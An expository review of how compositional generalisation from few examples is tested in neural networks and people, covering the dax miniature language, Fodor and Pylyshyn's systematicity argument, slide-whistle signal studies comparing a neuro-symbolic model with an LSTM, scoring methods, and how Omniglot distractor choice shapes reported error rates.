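# Compositional generalisation from few examples: how neural models compare with human learners, and how the comparison is measured

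## What it means to generalise compositionally from few examples

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules after learning those parts and rules separately. A child who understands "walk backwards" and then learns the word "skip" can follow the instruction "skip backwards" the first time they hear it. Psychologists and linguists study this ability because it seems to explain how people understand sentences that are new to them. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because they disagree about the extent to which neural networks have it. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connection strengths, called weights, instead of following rules that someone wrote in advance. To compare people with networks, experimenters invent a small system of words, signals or drawings, show a few examples of it, and then test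 combinations that the examples left out.

These experiments build on the older principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) credit its first explicit formulation to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who named it after his teacher Gottlob Frege. They also point out that a language can satisfy the principle while its speakers make no use of it. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised all 100 sentences whole. Nobody could tell the two apart on those sentences alone, so Evans proposed introducing an eleventh name in a single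 sentence. Only the speaker who knows the parts will then understand the new name with the other nine predicates. Tests of neural networks today follow much the same plan.

### A small example

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, invented a miniature language in which made-up words stand for rows of coloured circles. A fragment of it will serve here. Suppose that a learner receives three study examples:

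- "dax" means RED
- "wif" means GREEN
- "dax fep" means RED RED RED

The learner must use these examples to answer a test item, or query, "wif fep". The intended answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN. The words "dax" and "wif" are parts, each with its own colour, while "fep" expresses a rule. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, write the rule as ⟦u fep⟧ → ⟦u⟧⟦u⟧⟦u⟧, where the double brackets mean "the output for" and u can be any single colour word. Substituting "wif" for u turns ⟦wif fep⟧ into ⟦wif⟧⟦wif⟧⟦wif⟧, and each ⟦wif⟧ then becomes GREEN.

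The three examples also fit other answers. "Fep" might mean "add two reds", which would give GREEN RED RED, or "dax fep" might be an idiom with no bearing on "wif fep". With so few examples, the answer depends heavily on which of the fitting hypotheses a learner initially prefers, a preference that researchers call an inductive bias. Lake and Baroni gave their participants two examples of each rule, which leaves fewer hypotheses that fit. Even so, an answer counts as correct in such a test only if it follows the grammar that the experimenters had in mind.

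### Systematicity, productivity and combinatorial structure

A learner that answers "wif fep" correctly shows systematicity, the ability to use a known part in every position that its rules allow. Productivity is the ability to apply known rules to longer or more deeply nested items than the learner has met. In the full miniature language, "blicket" places one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN. The word "kiki" swaps the outputs of the instructions to its left and right. If "lug" means BLUE, then "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Someone who has practised "blicket" and "kiki" only in separate instructions and gets this one right has applied the rules to a more deeply nested instruction than any they practised.

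Combining familiar parts in new ways and handling longer sequences are overlapping abilities, since a longer sequence is also a new combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests them separately, using its productivity test only for sequences longer than any in the training data. The separation is worth keeping because a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. On a benchmark of simple commands, a model trained with Lake and Baroni's method had an error rate below 1% when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar construction, but 100% when the answers had to be longer than those in training.

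Combinatorial structure is a wider notion. A system has it when many signals are built from a small stock of reusable parts, whether or not the parts carry meaning. The English words "pit" and "tip" use the same three sounds, and the sound "p" means nothing in either. *Learning Evolved Combinatorial Symbols with a Neuro-symbolic Generative Model* (Hofer, Le and colleagues, 2021) studies signals that people produced on a slide whistle. As successive groups of participants learned the signals and passed them on, the signals came to share pieces such as a rising sweep or a short beep. A learner has to find these pieces and recognise them in a new order, but it doesn't need to know what a sweep means. In the dax language, the learner must also work out the meaning of a whole expression from the meanings of its words. Success with whistles is therefore good evidence that a learner can find and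 reuse parts, but much weaker evidence that it can compose meanings.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gave the dispute over neural networks its lasting form. It criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas a traveller can learn one page of a phrase book and remain ignorant of the rest. They argued that thought resembles language in this respect, and for the same reason: the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other. Connectionist networks, as they described them, have no such parts. One could build a network that represents John loving the girl but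 cannot represent the reverse, and connectionist theory would give no reason to expect otherwise. They concluded that a network could at most describe how the brain implements a system of symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity, and a network does not supply one merely by behaving systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could handle all four using a simple list. But if every speaker had all four, the list would not explain why, since a list of three is just as possible. An analysis into two terms and a relation would explain it. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, make the same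 point in terms of guarantees: the 1988 claim allowed that a network might happen to be systematic, but denied that association alone could ensure it.

One reply is that a symbolic system can be built to forbid bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, so the argument is about what a system does by default and what has to be stipulated. Lake and Baroni mention two older replies, that people are less rule-like than the argument assumes and that networks with more sophisticated architectures can be more systematic. Experiments can test both, at least in part. It is harder to test whether a network meets the demand for an explanation. A network that fails on "wif fep" lacks systematicity, but one that passes could have done so in several ways, and its score alone doesn't show which. This is one reason Willkomm and colleagues, like Goodale and Mascarenhas, hold that the challenge remains open.

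### The learners

Five kinds of learner appear in the experiments, and they differ most in what they bring to the test.

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them using only the study examples. In the fragment above, it would train on only three pairs of strings. Many settings of the weights fit those pairs, and little in the data favours the ones that also give GREEN GREEN GREEN. In Lake and Baroni's version, the network had fourteen study examples and still got every new query wrong.

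A meta-learned network is trained on many episodes, each a small learning problem with its own study examples and queries. The researchers generate these episodes and adjust the network's weights until it does well across all of them. In one episode "dax" may mean BLUE and "fep" may swap two colours, while in the next both words have different meanings. Storing a fixed meaning for "dax" in the weights is therefore useless, and the network does well only if it takes the meaning from the study examples, which are given together with the query as one long input. Because the weights stay fixed when the network is tested on a new language, Goodale and Mascarenhas think "pretraining" would be a better name for this process. The training episodes and the test can be very similar, which matters more than the name.

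Large pretrained models, such as those behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They also receive the study examples in the prompt and answer without changing their weights. Russin and colleagues suggest that this pretraining amounts to a kind of meta-learning. However, the designers of a meta-learning experiment generate every training episode themselves, while outside researchers often cannot find out what text a large model was trained on.

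A neuro-symbolic model combines neural networks with an explicit representation of discrete parts or rules. The model of Hofer and colleagues represents each whistle as a sequence of segments chosen from an inventory, and uses neural networks to translate between the segments and the continuous sound. A comparable model of the dax language would represent the rule for "fep" as an object with an empty slot that any colour word can fill. The ability to reuse parts and rules is built into such models, but their designers must decide beforehand what form a part or rule can take.

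Human participants bring prior knowledge to these tests. Someone who has seen three examples of the dax language also has a native language and years of schooling, and already knows what "three times" means. Experimenters try to limit how much this helps. Lake and Baroni gave each participant a different random pairing of words with colours, and Hofer and colleagues chose the slide whistle because hardly anyone has experience of it. These precautions cannot remove everything an adult already knows. When a person beats a network that started from scratch, much of the gap may come from this prior knowledge, and a test that matches only the number of study examples cannot show how much.

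### New relative to what

Researchers call a test item out-of-distribution when it differs in a stated way from what the learner was trained on. The term is ambiguous for a meta-learned network, because an item can differ from the study examples in its own episode or from the episodes used for meta-training.

No study example contains "wif fep", so it is new relative to the study examples. But the network may have practised on thousands of episodes in which some word came after a colour word and tripled it, with only the labels differing. Now suppose that the invented language puts the rule word first, so that "fep dax" means RED RED RED and the query is "fep wif". To most readers this will look like the same puzzle. In Lake and Baroni's training episodes, however, a rule word that took one argument always followed it, so the whole episode is new relative to everything the network was trained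 on.

A network could answer "wif fep" correctly and still fail on "fep wif". Suppose training has led it to find the study example that ends in the same word as the query, copy that example's output, and replace the old colour with the new one. For "wif fep" it finds "dax fep", copies RED RED RED and changes the reds to greens. This works for every assignment of words to colours. For "fep wif", the example with the same last word is plain "wif", so the network outputs a single GREEN. Real networks may not use this exact shortcut, but any method that relies on a regularity of the training episodes will score perfectly on new words and fail on new kinds of rule.

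Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning works when the test episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if the queries are unlike the study examples, but should not be expected to work otherwise. Both 2026 critiques report failures on rules whose form or length was absent from training.

For a network trained from scratch, a phrase that is absent from the study examples is also absent from the training data, because the study examples are its only training data. For a large pretrained model, a phrase can be absent from the study examples but present in the training data, and this is hard to rule out. A researcher can check that "wif fep" is missing from the prompt, but can seldom show that nothing similar occurs in the training text. Researchers who claim that a model generalises out of distribution therefore need to state whether they mean relative to the study examples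 or to all the training data.

### How the scores work

A score should be compared with a baseline, such as what a learner would get by guessing. In a three-way choice, chance is one in three, but it is far lower when the learner must produce the answer. Lake and Baroni's participants had six colours to choose from, so a random answer of the right length has a 1 in 36 (2.8%) chance of matching a two-circle target and a 1 in 216 chance of matching a three-circle target. Sometimes a better baseline is to give the same answer every time. In a concept-learning task that Lake, Jagadish and Jiang reanalysed, people decided whether each object in a set fitted a hidden rule. They were right 78% of the time, while coin flips would be expected to score 50% and always answering "no" would have scored 56%.

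Exact match counts an answer as right only if every element is right. If the target is GREEN GREEN GREEN, the answer GREEN GREEN RED scores zero, the same as RED RED RED. If a model gets each symbol right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its exact-match score will be about 90% on two-symbol answers and 66% on eight-symbol answers. A lower score on longer answers may therefore reflect small errors adding up, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the rule.

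Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model answers as people do, but one way to do so is to compare choice probabilities. For example, in a three-way trial, 70% of people might choose the first candidate (the correct one), 20% the second and 10% the third. Model A always chooses the first, while Model B chooses the three with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hofer and colleagues measure the distance between model and human choices with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is 0.37 for Model A and 0.14 for Model B, so Model B is closer to people even though it is less accurate.

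Gaps of this sort can be very large on a single item. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine answers across many experiments, gives an example from the number game, in which participants see some numbers produced by an unknown program and judge whether it would also produce another. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people accepted 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. People seem to have also given weight to the possibility that the numbers cluster in the teens and thirties. This trial comes from a selection of severe disagreements, so it is weak evidence of the typical gap.

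With free answers there are too many possible responses to tabulate in this way, and researchers turn to the log-likelihood of the human answers. They ask how probable the model makes each answer that a person actually gave, take the natural logarithm, and add the results. The total is negative, and closer to zero is better. There is an obvious snag. If a model is certain of GREEN GREEN GREEN and one participant clicks GREEN RED GREEN, that answer has probability zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and a single slip rules the model out. The usual repair is a lapse rate, written λ, the assumed share of responses that are random. The probability of a symbol s becomes

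P(s) = (1 − λ) × P_M(s) + λ / |S|,

where P_M(s) is the model's own prediction and |S| is the number of possible symbols. In the miniature language |S| is seven, for six colours and a marker that ends the answer. With λ = 0.07, a symbol that the model expects has probability 0.94 and any other has 0.01. A participant who answers GREEN GREEN GREEN and then stops contributes 4 × ln 0.94, or −0.25. One who answers GREEN RED GREEN contributes −4.79, for a total of −5.04. A rival model that gives these two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 totals −2.53 and wins, because it left room for the mistake. This matters in practice, since people in Lake and Baroni's experiment departed from the intended grammar in about a fifth of their answers.

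Differences between log-likelihoods are easier to interpret than the totals. Lake and Baroni counted one model as better than another on this task only if the gap was at least 8 points. A gap of 8 points means that the whole set of human answers is about 3,000 times as probable under the better model. Totals from different experiments can't be compared, because they grow with the number of answers. The lapse rate also matters, because a high value means that the model fits the data partly by treating them as noise. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang note that the best earlier model of the concept-learning task had treated about half of the object labels as random.

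## Whistled signals: one study with classification, reproduction and a human comparison

Hofer and colleagues trained two models on whistled signals, then tested whether they could recognise a reproduction of a whistle, decide which whistle belonged with a handful of others, and reproduce whistles that were new to them. The researchers also collected people's answers for the first two kinds of test.

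### Where the whistles came from

Adults tend to divide a made-up spoken word into the consonants and vowels of their own language, so speech is a poor test of whether they can find the parts of an unfamiliar system. Few adults have such habits for a slide whistle, a tube with a plunger that changes the pitch as it moves. In *Cultural emergence of combinatorial structure in an artificial whistled language*, Verhoef, Kirby and Padden chose the instrument for this reason and because beginners can easily make many different sounds with it.

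A whistle is a continuous curve of pitch over time, so the learner also has to decide where to cut it and which pieces count as the same. In written words such as "wif fep", a space shows where one part stops and the next begins. In a simple tube closed at one end, the frequency is the speed of sound divided by four times the length of the air column. Pushing the plunger in by 3 cm therefore raises the pitch by about three semitones if the column was 19 cm long, but by almost ten if it was 7 cm long. A learner could treat the two rises as one gesture made in two places or as two different sounds.

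Verhoef and colleagues used iterated learning, in which each participant learns from what the previous participant produced. Forty people took part, in four chains of ten. The first participant in each chain heard twelve whistles chosen to have no building blocks in common. In each of four rounds, each participant imitated every whistle and then reproduced all twelve from memory. The reproductions from the last round became the next participant's study examples.

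Few people can remember twelve whistles perfectly after four rounds, and participants made systematic mistakes. They produced mirror images of whistles they had heard, repeated a whistle to make a longer one, or joined pieces of two whistles. In one chain, the fifth participant added a mirrored version of an existing whistle, and the sixth used one of the pair as part of a new whistle. The seventh turned this into a regular pattern that also included repeated versions of the original two, and later participants kept it. By the end, the whistles in each chain were built from a few recurring pieces, with rules that differed between chains. In the first chain, for example, slides always went down before they went up.

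Two measurements support this description. The difference between what participants heard and what they reproduced fell over the generations, so the later sets were easier to learn. The average distance from each whistle to the most similar whistle in its set also fell. Verhoef and colleagues note that whistles can become more alike without sharing parts, so they treat the second result only as suggestive.

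They also distinguish between superficial structure, which an outside observer can find in the signals, and productive structure, which learners use. Their evidence that people used the structure was improved recall, the way participants invented whistles, and participants' reports of their own strategies. A later game used the final whistles of these chains to test more directly whether people use the structure. Players heard six whistles from a friendly alien species and then judged whether other whistles came from friendly or hostile aliens. In one version, each species used the whistles of a single chain, and the median player classified 47 of the 54 unfamiliar items correctly. In the other version, the whistles of two chains were mixed across both species, and the median was 23.5.

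Guessing would score 27, but always answering "hostile" would score 36, because two thirds of the unfamiliar items came from hostile aliens. The players in the first version also scored well above 36. In a repeat with re-synthesised sounds, which removed most traces of individual whistling style, the median was 41 for the same two chains and 31 for the other two. Although 31 is below 36, a measure that corrects for a preference for one answer still showed some learning. Some sets of whistles evidently gave listeners much more to generalise from than others.

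### The chains behind the model study

Hofer and colleagues drew on a larger experiment from Hofer and Levy (2019), *Iconicity and Structure in the Emergence of Combinatoriality*. Participants played an on-screen version of the whistle, moving the plunger with a mouse and pressing the space bar to make a sound. The experiment had 15 chains of 10 generations, with one person per generation. Each miniature language had eight whistles, each naming an unfamiliar object, so the chains produced 1,200 signals in total.

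Each participant went through five learning blocks, imitating every whistle, and then took an eight-trial test. In each trial they heard a whistle and chose between two objects. Those who got at least six right went on to record the whole language, believing they were teaching it to a computer program. Of the 250 people who entered the main experiment, 164 reached this threshold. Someone guessing would reach it about one time in seven, so the filter was not strict, but it meant that the whistles were mostly passed on by people who had learned something. Hofer and Levy also replaced the 7% of signals that were too similar to others in the same language, usually with a recording the participant had made during learning.

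The language at the end of the first chain seems to consist of three building blocks: a short beep at various pitches, a long sweep, and a wiggly stretch of alternating pitches. To check whether such structure had increased in general, Hofer and Levy asked 314 new participants to rate languages shown as drawings of the pitch movements. As a control, some raters saw scrambled languages, made by mixing whistles from different chains of the same generation. Ratings rose over the generations for both intact and scrambled languages, but more for the intact ones (p = 0.02). Since ratings of the scrambled languages also rose, part of the effect came from changes that happened in every chain. Only the extra rise for intact languages can be attributed to whistles sharing parts with others in their own language.

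The rule against near-duplicates in the earlier chains helped keep signals distinct, as the need to communicate does in real languages. If people only had to learn and repeat signals, the easiest language would be one whistle for everything. Hofer, Kirby and Levy (2023), in *Simplicity and Informativeness in the Evolution of Combinatorial Structure*, therefore combined iterated learning with a game in which participants had to communicate. They concluded that combinatorial structure is not inevitable and arises from a trade-off between keeping signals simple and making them informative.

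Because of this origin, the whistles are a good test of whether a model learns like a human, but not a neutral test of learning ability. Every signal in the later generations had passed through several people's memories, and those that did not suit human learners had changed or disappeared. A model with preferences like those of human learners therefore has an advantage on the whistles. They are useful for studying those preferences, which was one of the aims of Hofer and colleagues, but a model that does badly on them might do better on signals with another kind of regularity.

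### A model with explicit parts

The neuro-symbolic model of Hofer and colleagues treats each whistle as the result of a short discrete description. It first divides the signal into segments, then assigns each segment discrete codes for its mean pitch, the finer variation around that mean, and whether the whistle is on or off. The researchers built two versions of the model, which divide the signal in different ways.

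A model could describe a whistle with a low beep, a pause and a rising sweep in three segments: "low, flat, on", then "off", then "middle, rising, on". Two people will never produce exactly the same curve when they perform this whistle, but small differences will often leave the codes unchanged. Separating mean pitch from finer variation also lets the model reuse a shape at another pitch, as the language with beeps at various pitches requires. With ten codes for pitch and ten for shape, for example, a model could describe a hundred kinds of sounding segment, and it could represent a new whistle as a new sequence of existing codes.

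A neural network, the renderer, turns the codes back into a continuous signal. The model uses this signal to compute how probable any whistle is under a given description. The closer the whistle's curve is to the rendered one, the higher its probability.

Recognising a whistle means going in the other direction, from the curve to the description, and there the model faces many possibilities. The sweep might be one segment or two, and a slightly wobbly beep might count as flat or varying. Checking every description would take too long. The model instead draws a sample of descriptions and gives each one a weight. In the standard form of this method, called importance sampling, the weight is high if the description is plausible and accounts well for the signal, with a correction for how readily the sampling procedure proposes it. If z₁ to z_K are the sampled descriptions of a whistle x, and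 w₁ to w_K are their weights, scaled to add up to one, then the probability of another whistle x′ as a reproduction of x is approximately

p(x′ | x) ≈ w₁ p(x′ | z₁) + w₂ p(x′ | z₂) + … + w_K p(x′ | z_K).

The model therefore compares two whistles by checking whether the same description could have produced both. It can accept a slower or higher-pitched version of the same parts as a match, if the codes allow it, and reject a whistle with a similar overall contour but different parts.

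### A model without them

The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence network built from LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which process a signal step by step and can store information from earlier steps. An encoder summarises the whistle as a list of numbers, and a decoder produces a whistle from that summary, also step by step, which gives p(x′ | x) directly.

The baseline has no inventory and no segments. It could learn to represent a sweep the same way wherever the sweep occurs, but nothing in its design encourages this. It has a few hundred whistles to learn from, and storing each one whole may be easier. A network that does this, like the speaker in Evans's example who memorised all 100 sentences, should do poorly on signals that put familiar parts in a new order.

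### Turning a model into a participant

Both models choose among candidates in the same way. If x is the target and x′_c is candidate c, the probability of choosing c is proportional to the probability of x′_c as a reproduction of x:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x′_c | x).

As an invented example, suppose that the neuro-symbolic model has sampled two descriptions of the target, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The first gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.020, 0.002 and 0.0005, and the second gives them 0.005, 0.010 and 0.0005. The weighted averages are 0.0185, 0.0028 and 0.0005. Dividing each by their total makes the probabilities add up to one, so the model chooses A with probability 0.85, B with 0.13 and C with 0.02. Researchers can compare these graded preferences with the proportions of people who choose each candidate.

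The rule doesn't account for how probable a candidate is in general. A model might give a plain short beep a high probability after almost any target, so the rule could pick the beep even when it had little to do with the target. Dividing each candidate's score by its overall probability would correct for this if the wrong answers were random whistles. Both models use the same rule, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but some of their errors could come from the rule rather than from what they have learned about whistles.

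### Recognising a reproduction

The models trained on 800 signals. In the first test, they had to pick the true reproduction of a target whistle from three options. Hofer and colleagues gave the same task to 108 people.

The two versions of the neuro-symbolic model scored 0.83 and 0.78, where chance is 0.33. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29), so the results give little reason to prefer one way of dividing up whistles to the other, and little evidence of where people place the boundaries. Hofer and colleagues report that their model outperformed the baseline at both finding the right answer and matching people's choices. Their text gives no accuracy for the baseline, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

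The study measured human-likeness with the L2 distance, where smaller is better. If most people choose correctly on most trials, a more accurate model will also tend to be closer to people, so the neuro-symbolic model's advantage on human-likeness may partly reflect its higher accuracy. Trials on which many people make the same mistake would separate the two measures, because a model could match people there only by being wrong.

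The researchers also made a set of challenge trials by hand. Such trials can test a particular weakness that ordinary distractors would miss, but the researchers had no human answers for them. A model's success therefore shows only that it can meet the criterion the researchers had in mind. The results can't show whether the model behaves like a person or whether people would have found the trials easy. Hand-made trials are also risky when the same team designs the model, because the team's ideas about what makes two whistles similar can shape both.

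### Recognising a language

The next task tests more directly whether learners pick up on shared parts. The learner receives four whistles from one language and must choose which further signal belongs to the same language. The right answer does not reproduce any of the four, so matching whole signals is not enough. The learner has to notice what the examples have in common, such as a recurring beep or a tendency to start with a sweep. Hofer and colleagues collected answers from 96 people.

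Languages from later generations should be easier here, since their whistles have more in common. The estimated effect of generation on accuracy was 0.055 for people, 0.032 for the neuro-symbolic model and 0.016 for the baseline, though the baseline's effect was not significant. People thus benefited most from the structure that had built up along the chains.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this ordering. Averaged over all generations, neither model beat chance on the language task. A rising line whose average is at chance has to start below it, so the neuro-symbolic model's slope may come partly from poor answers on early languages. Also, a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, so the gap between 0.032 and 0.016 would need its own test before anyone could conclude that explicit parts made the difference.

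The model did well at deciding whether two whistles were versions of the same signal, for which a good description of one whistle is enough. To recognise a language, where its average was poor, it also has to work out from four examples which parts and sequences that language uses most, and an inventory shared by all whistles doesn't contain this information. The alien game suggests that listeners can learn such patterns, although its players heard six whistles five times each, and their advantage was small on the less structured pair of chains.

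### Reproducing unfamiliar signals

In the reproduction task, the models had to reproduce whistles they had not been trained on. The baseline often produced something close to a training signal and lost the structure of the new whistle. The neuro-symbolic model kept more of that structure. The baseline's failure is what one would expect of a learner that stores whole signals, because it has no stored match for a new arrangement of parts and produces the nearest familiar whistle instead.

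A classification test alone could easily have hidden this. To choose among three candidates, a model only needs to give the right one a higher probability than the other two, and a rough memory of the whistle's contour may be enough for that. To reproduce a whistle, it must get the number, order and shape of the parts right with no candidates to choose from. Using both tasks gives more information about the baseline than using either alone.

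Hofer and colleagues judged the reproductions by eye, however. Readers can see that one curve resembles the original more than another does, but they cannot tell how often this happens or by how much. The examples shown may also be clearer than most. Verhoef and colleagues, for instance, had already measured such differences with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two signals in time until they line up as well as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. Applying this kind of measure to every unfamiliar whistle would have shown whether the baseline's copying was a general pattern. The study also has no human reproductions of the same test whistles to compare with the models' reproductions, so the human comparison covers only the choice tasks.

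### What the comparison can support

The two systems differ in more than whether they represent parts explicitly. The neuro-symbolic model learned its primitives, the basic pieces it builds signals from, from a separate dataset that the researchers had prepared. If those primitives are suitable, the model has solved a large part of the problem before it hears any of the 800 whistles. A version that had to learn its primitives from those whistles alone would help show how much of the gain comes from representing parts explicitly.

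The comparison also covers just one neural network, an LSTM trained on only 800 signals. By 2021, transformers had largely replaced LSTMs in language processing, and Lake and Baroni later used a transformer for their meta-learned network. The study does not show how a network would perform if it had first trained at length on other sounds, or had practised on many small whistle languages as Lake and Baroni's network practised on many miniature vocabularies.

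The human participants also brought prior knowledge to the whistles. They had heard speech and music all their lives and were used to sounds being made of repeatable pieces. Neither model had such knowledge, apart from the pieces that the neuro-symbolic model had learned in advance.

The conclusion became broader when Hofer presented the work as the third study of a doctoral thesis. According to the abstract that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published for the December 2022 thesis defence, neural networks without suitable inductive biases fail to make the generalisations that people make. Read strictly, this is hard to dispute, because a network that generalised like people would presumably count as having suitable biases. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, on these whistles, a small network with no built-in parts copied familiar signals, while a model with built-in parts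 could recombine them.

Hofer later moved from whistled signals to writing. In a 2024 study, Hofer, Jiang, Levy, Tenenbaum and others used a method called library learning to look for structure in logographic writing, in which characters stand for words or parts of words. A library-learning program builds a collection of reusable pieces from the examples so that it can describe all of them more briefly. This may answer the objection about prepared primitives, because the designers do not have to supply every piece beforehand, though they still have to choose the simpler operations that a piece can contain.

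## How wrong answers are chosen in classification tests

The score on a multiple-choice test depends on the wrong answers as well as on the learner. Hofer and colleagues asked their whistle models to pick a reproduction out of three candidates, and the scores would probably have been lower if the two wrong candidates, or distractors, had sounded more like the target. The clearest evidence comes from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, because research groups have tested models on the same characters with different distractors. Their results often appear side by side under one name, although some of the tests are harder than others.

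### The original Omniglot test

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and 20 people drew each character. The alphabets include Hebrew, Korean and Greek, as well as scripts invented for television shows and games. In *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process* (2013), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum compared Omniglot with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with only ten classes but 6,000 examples of each. They randomly assigned 30 alphabets (964 characters) to background training and 20 (659 characters) to evaluation, but made sure that the background set included the six most common alphabets.

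Each trial presents one drawing of an unfamiliar character and 20 choices, one of which is the same character. All 20 choices come from the same alphabet, and random guessing is right 5% of the time. One person drew all the choices and another drew the character to be matched, so handwriting style doesn't reveal the answer. If an alphabet had more than 20 characters, the researchers picked a varied set, which probably made the wrong answers a little easier to tell apart than in a random set.

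The best-known results come from *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015). Forty participants each did one trial from each of ten alphabets, so nobody saw the same character twice. They chose wrongly in 4.5% of the 400 trials. The researchers later called this an upper bound on human error, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

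Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as a short program for drawing it, had an error rate of 3.3%, or about 13 errors in 400. That is five fewer errors than people made, a gap too small to show that BPL is better than people. A simple convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images at the time, had an error rate of 13.5%. It had learned to tell the 964 background characters apart, and the researchers used its learned features to compare the query with each choice.

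Two fixed rules show how hard the trials are for a learner with no background training. In the 2013 study, picking the choice whose pixels best matched the query gave an error rate of 78.3%. In 2015, a rule that measured the distance from the ink in one image to the nearest ink in the other reduced the error rate to 38.8%. A crude comparison of shapes can therefore solve about three fifths of the trials, and the differences between good models come from the rest.

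### Distractors from other alphabets

Suppose a model can recognise which alphabet a character belongs to but can't tell characters within an alphabet apart. In the original test, all 20 choices come from the same alphabet, so the model has to guess and scores 5% on average. The same model would score 100% if the 20 choices came from 20 different alphabets, because only one would match.

Real tests can lie between these extremes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced a version of the Omniglot test that many later researchers adopted, in which the choices are picked regardless of alphabet. Some of them may therefore share a script. If each choice comes at random from one of m equally common alphabets, the script-only model guesses among the choices that match the query's script, and its expected score is

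(m / 20) × (1 − (1 − 1/m)²⁰).

In a 20-way test, a model that recognises only the alphabet and guesses among the characters from it would score 5% on average if all the characters came from one alphabet, 44% if they were drawn from ten, and 83% if they were drawn from fifty. The 2016 version left about ten alphabets for testing, so 44% is the more relevant figure. A model still has to distinguish characters to score 95%, but recognising the alphabet can account for much of that score.

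Some current systems come close to this imaginary model. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tests models that transcribe images of text in many scripts. Given Telugu text, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote in Telugu script 98% of the time and RolmOCR did so every time, but neither produced a transcription accurate enough to count as correct. Both models could score nearly full marks on a test whose wrong answers were all in other scripts.

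The effect of distractors is easiest to measure with a model whose training is the same in both tests. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, describe one with no background training. It treats a character's ink as a cloud of points and summarises the cloud with ten overlapping blobs, each covering part of the character. It then samples extra points from the blobs and picks the choice whose cloud overlaps most with the query's, with a penalty for parts that don't match.

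This model scored 84.2% when its 20 choices could come from any alphabet and 71.0% when they all came from a single alphabet, so its error rate almost doubled. With five choices, the scores were 95.1% and 86.6%. Zou and Kurtz had tuned two of the model's settings on separate characters, but they used the same settings throughout, so the distractors are the likely cause of the difference.

### What changed along with the distractors

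Researchers more often quote results for prototypical networks, but that comparison is harder to interpret. These networks turn each image into a list of numbers and assign a query to the class whose examples lie closest. They are meta-learned on episodes drawn from the background characters. The published version had an error rate of 4.0% when the choices could come from any alphabet. When Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained it for the original test in *The Omniglot challenge*, its error rate was 13.7%. The table gives their error rates for 20-choice trials, in per cent.

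| Learner | Same alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Same alphabet, 5 background alphabets | Same alphabet, rotated characters added to training | Any alphabet, rotated characters added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5 | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The change of distractors explains only part of the fall in error rate from 13.7% to 4.0%. The network with the lower error rate had trained on 1,200 characters from 40 alphabets, and its developers counted rotations of each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters, so it had 4,800 training classes instead of 964. When Lake and colleagues added rotated characters but kept the same-alphabet test, the error rate was 6.0%. The larger training set therefore accounts for 7.7 of the 9.7 percentage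 points. The other two points may be due to the different distractors, the ten extra background alphabets, or both.

The human error rate of 4.5% applies only to same-alphabet trials. A network with a 4.0% error rate on trials that draw distractors from any alphabet has not beaten people, because people would presumably also make fewer mistakes with easier distractors.

### Five alphabets and rotated characters

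Most people learn to read far fewer than 30 alphabets, so Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum also provided two "minimal" splits for a fairer comparison with human experience. Each split has only five background alphabets, with about 146 characters on average, and uses the same test. BPL's error rates were 4.3% and 4.0% on the two splits, barely worse than with 30 alphabets. The convolutional network's error rates rose to 24.0% and 22.3%, and the prototypical network's to 30.8% and 29.3%.

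The prototypical network had matched the simple convolutional network when both had 30 alphabets, so reducing the background training hurt meta-learning more. This makes sense for a method that has to learn from the background characters which differences matter, since five alphabets contain few examples of such differences. BPL assumes from the start that people make characters from pen strokes. It also learned from recordings of the pen movements, while the networks received only finished images, so its advantage on the minimal splits reflects both its design and its richer training data.

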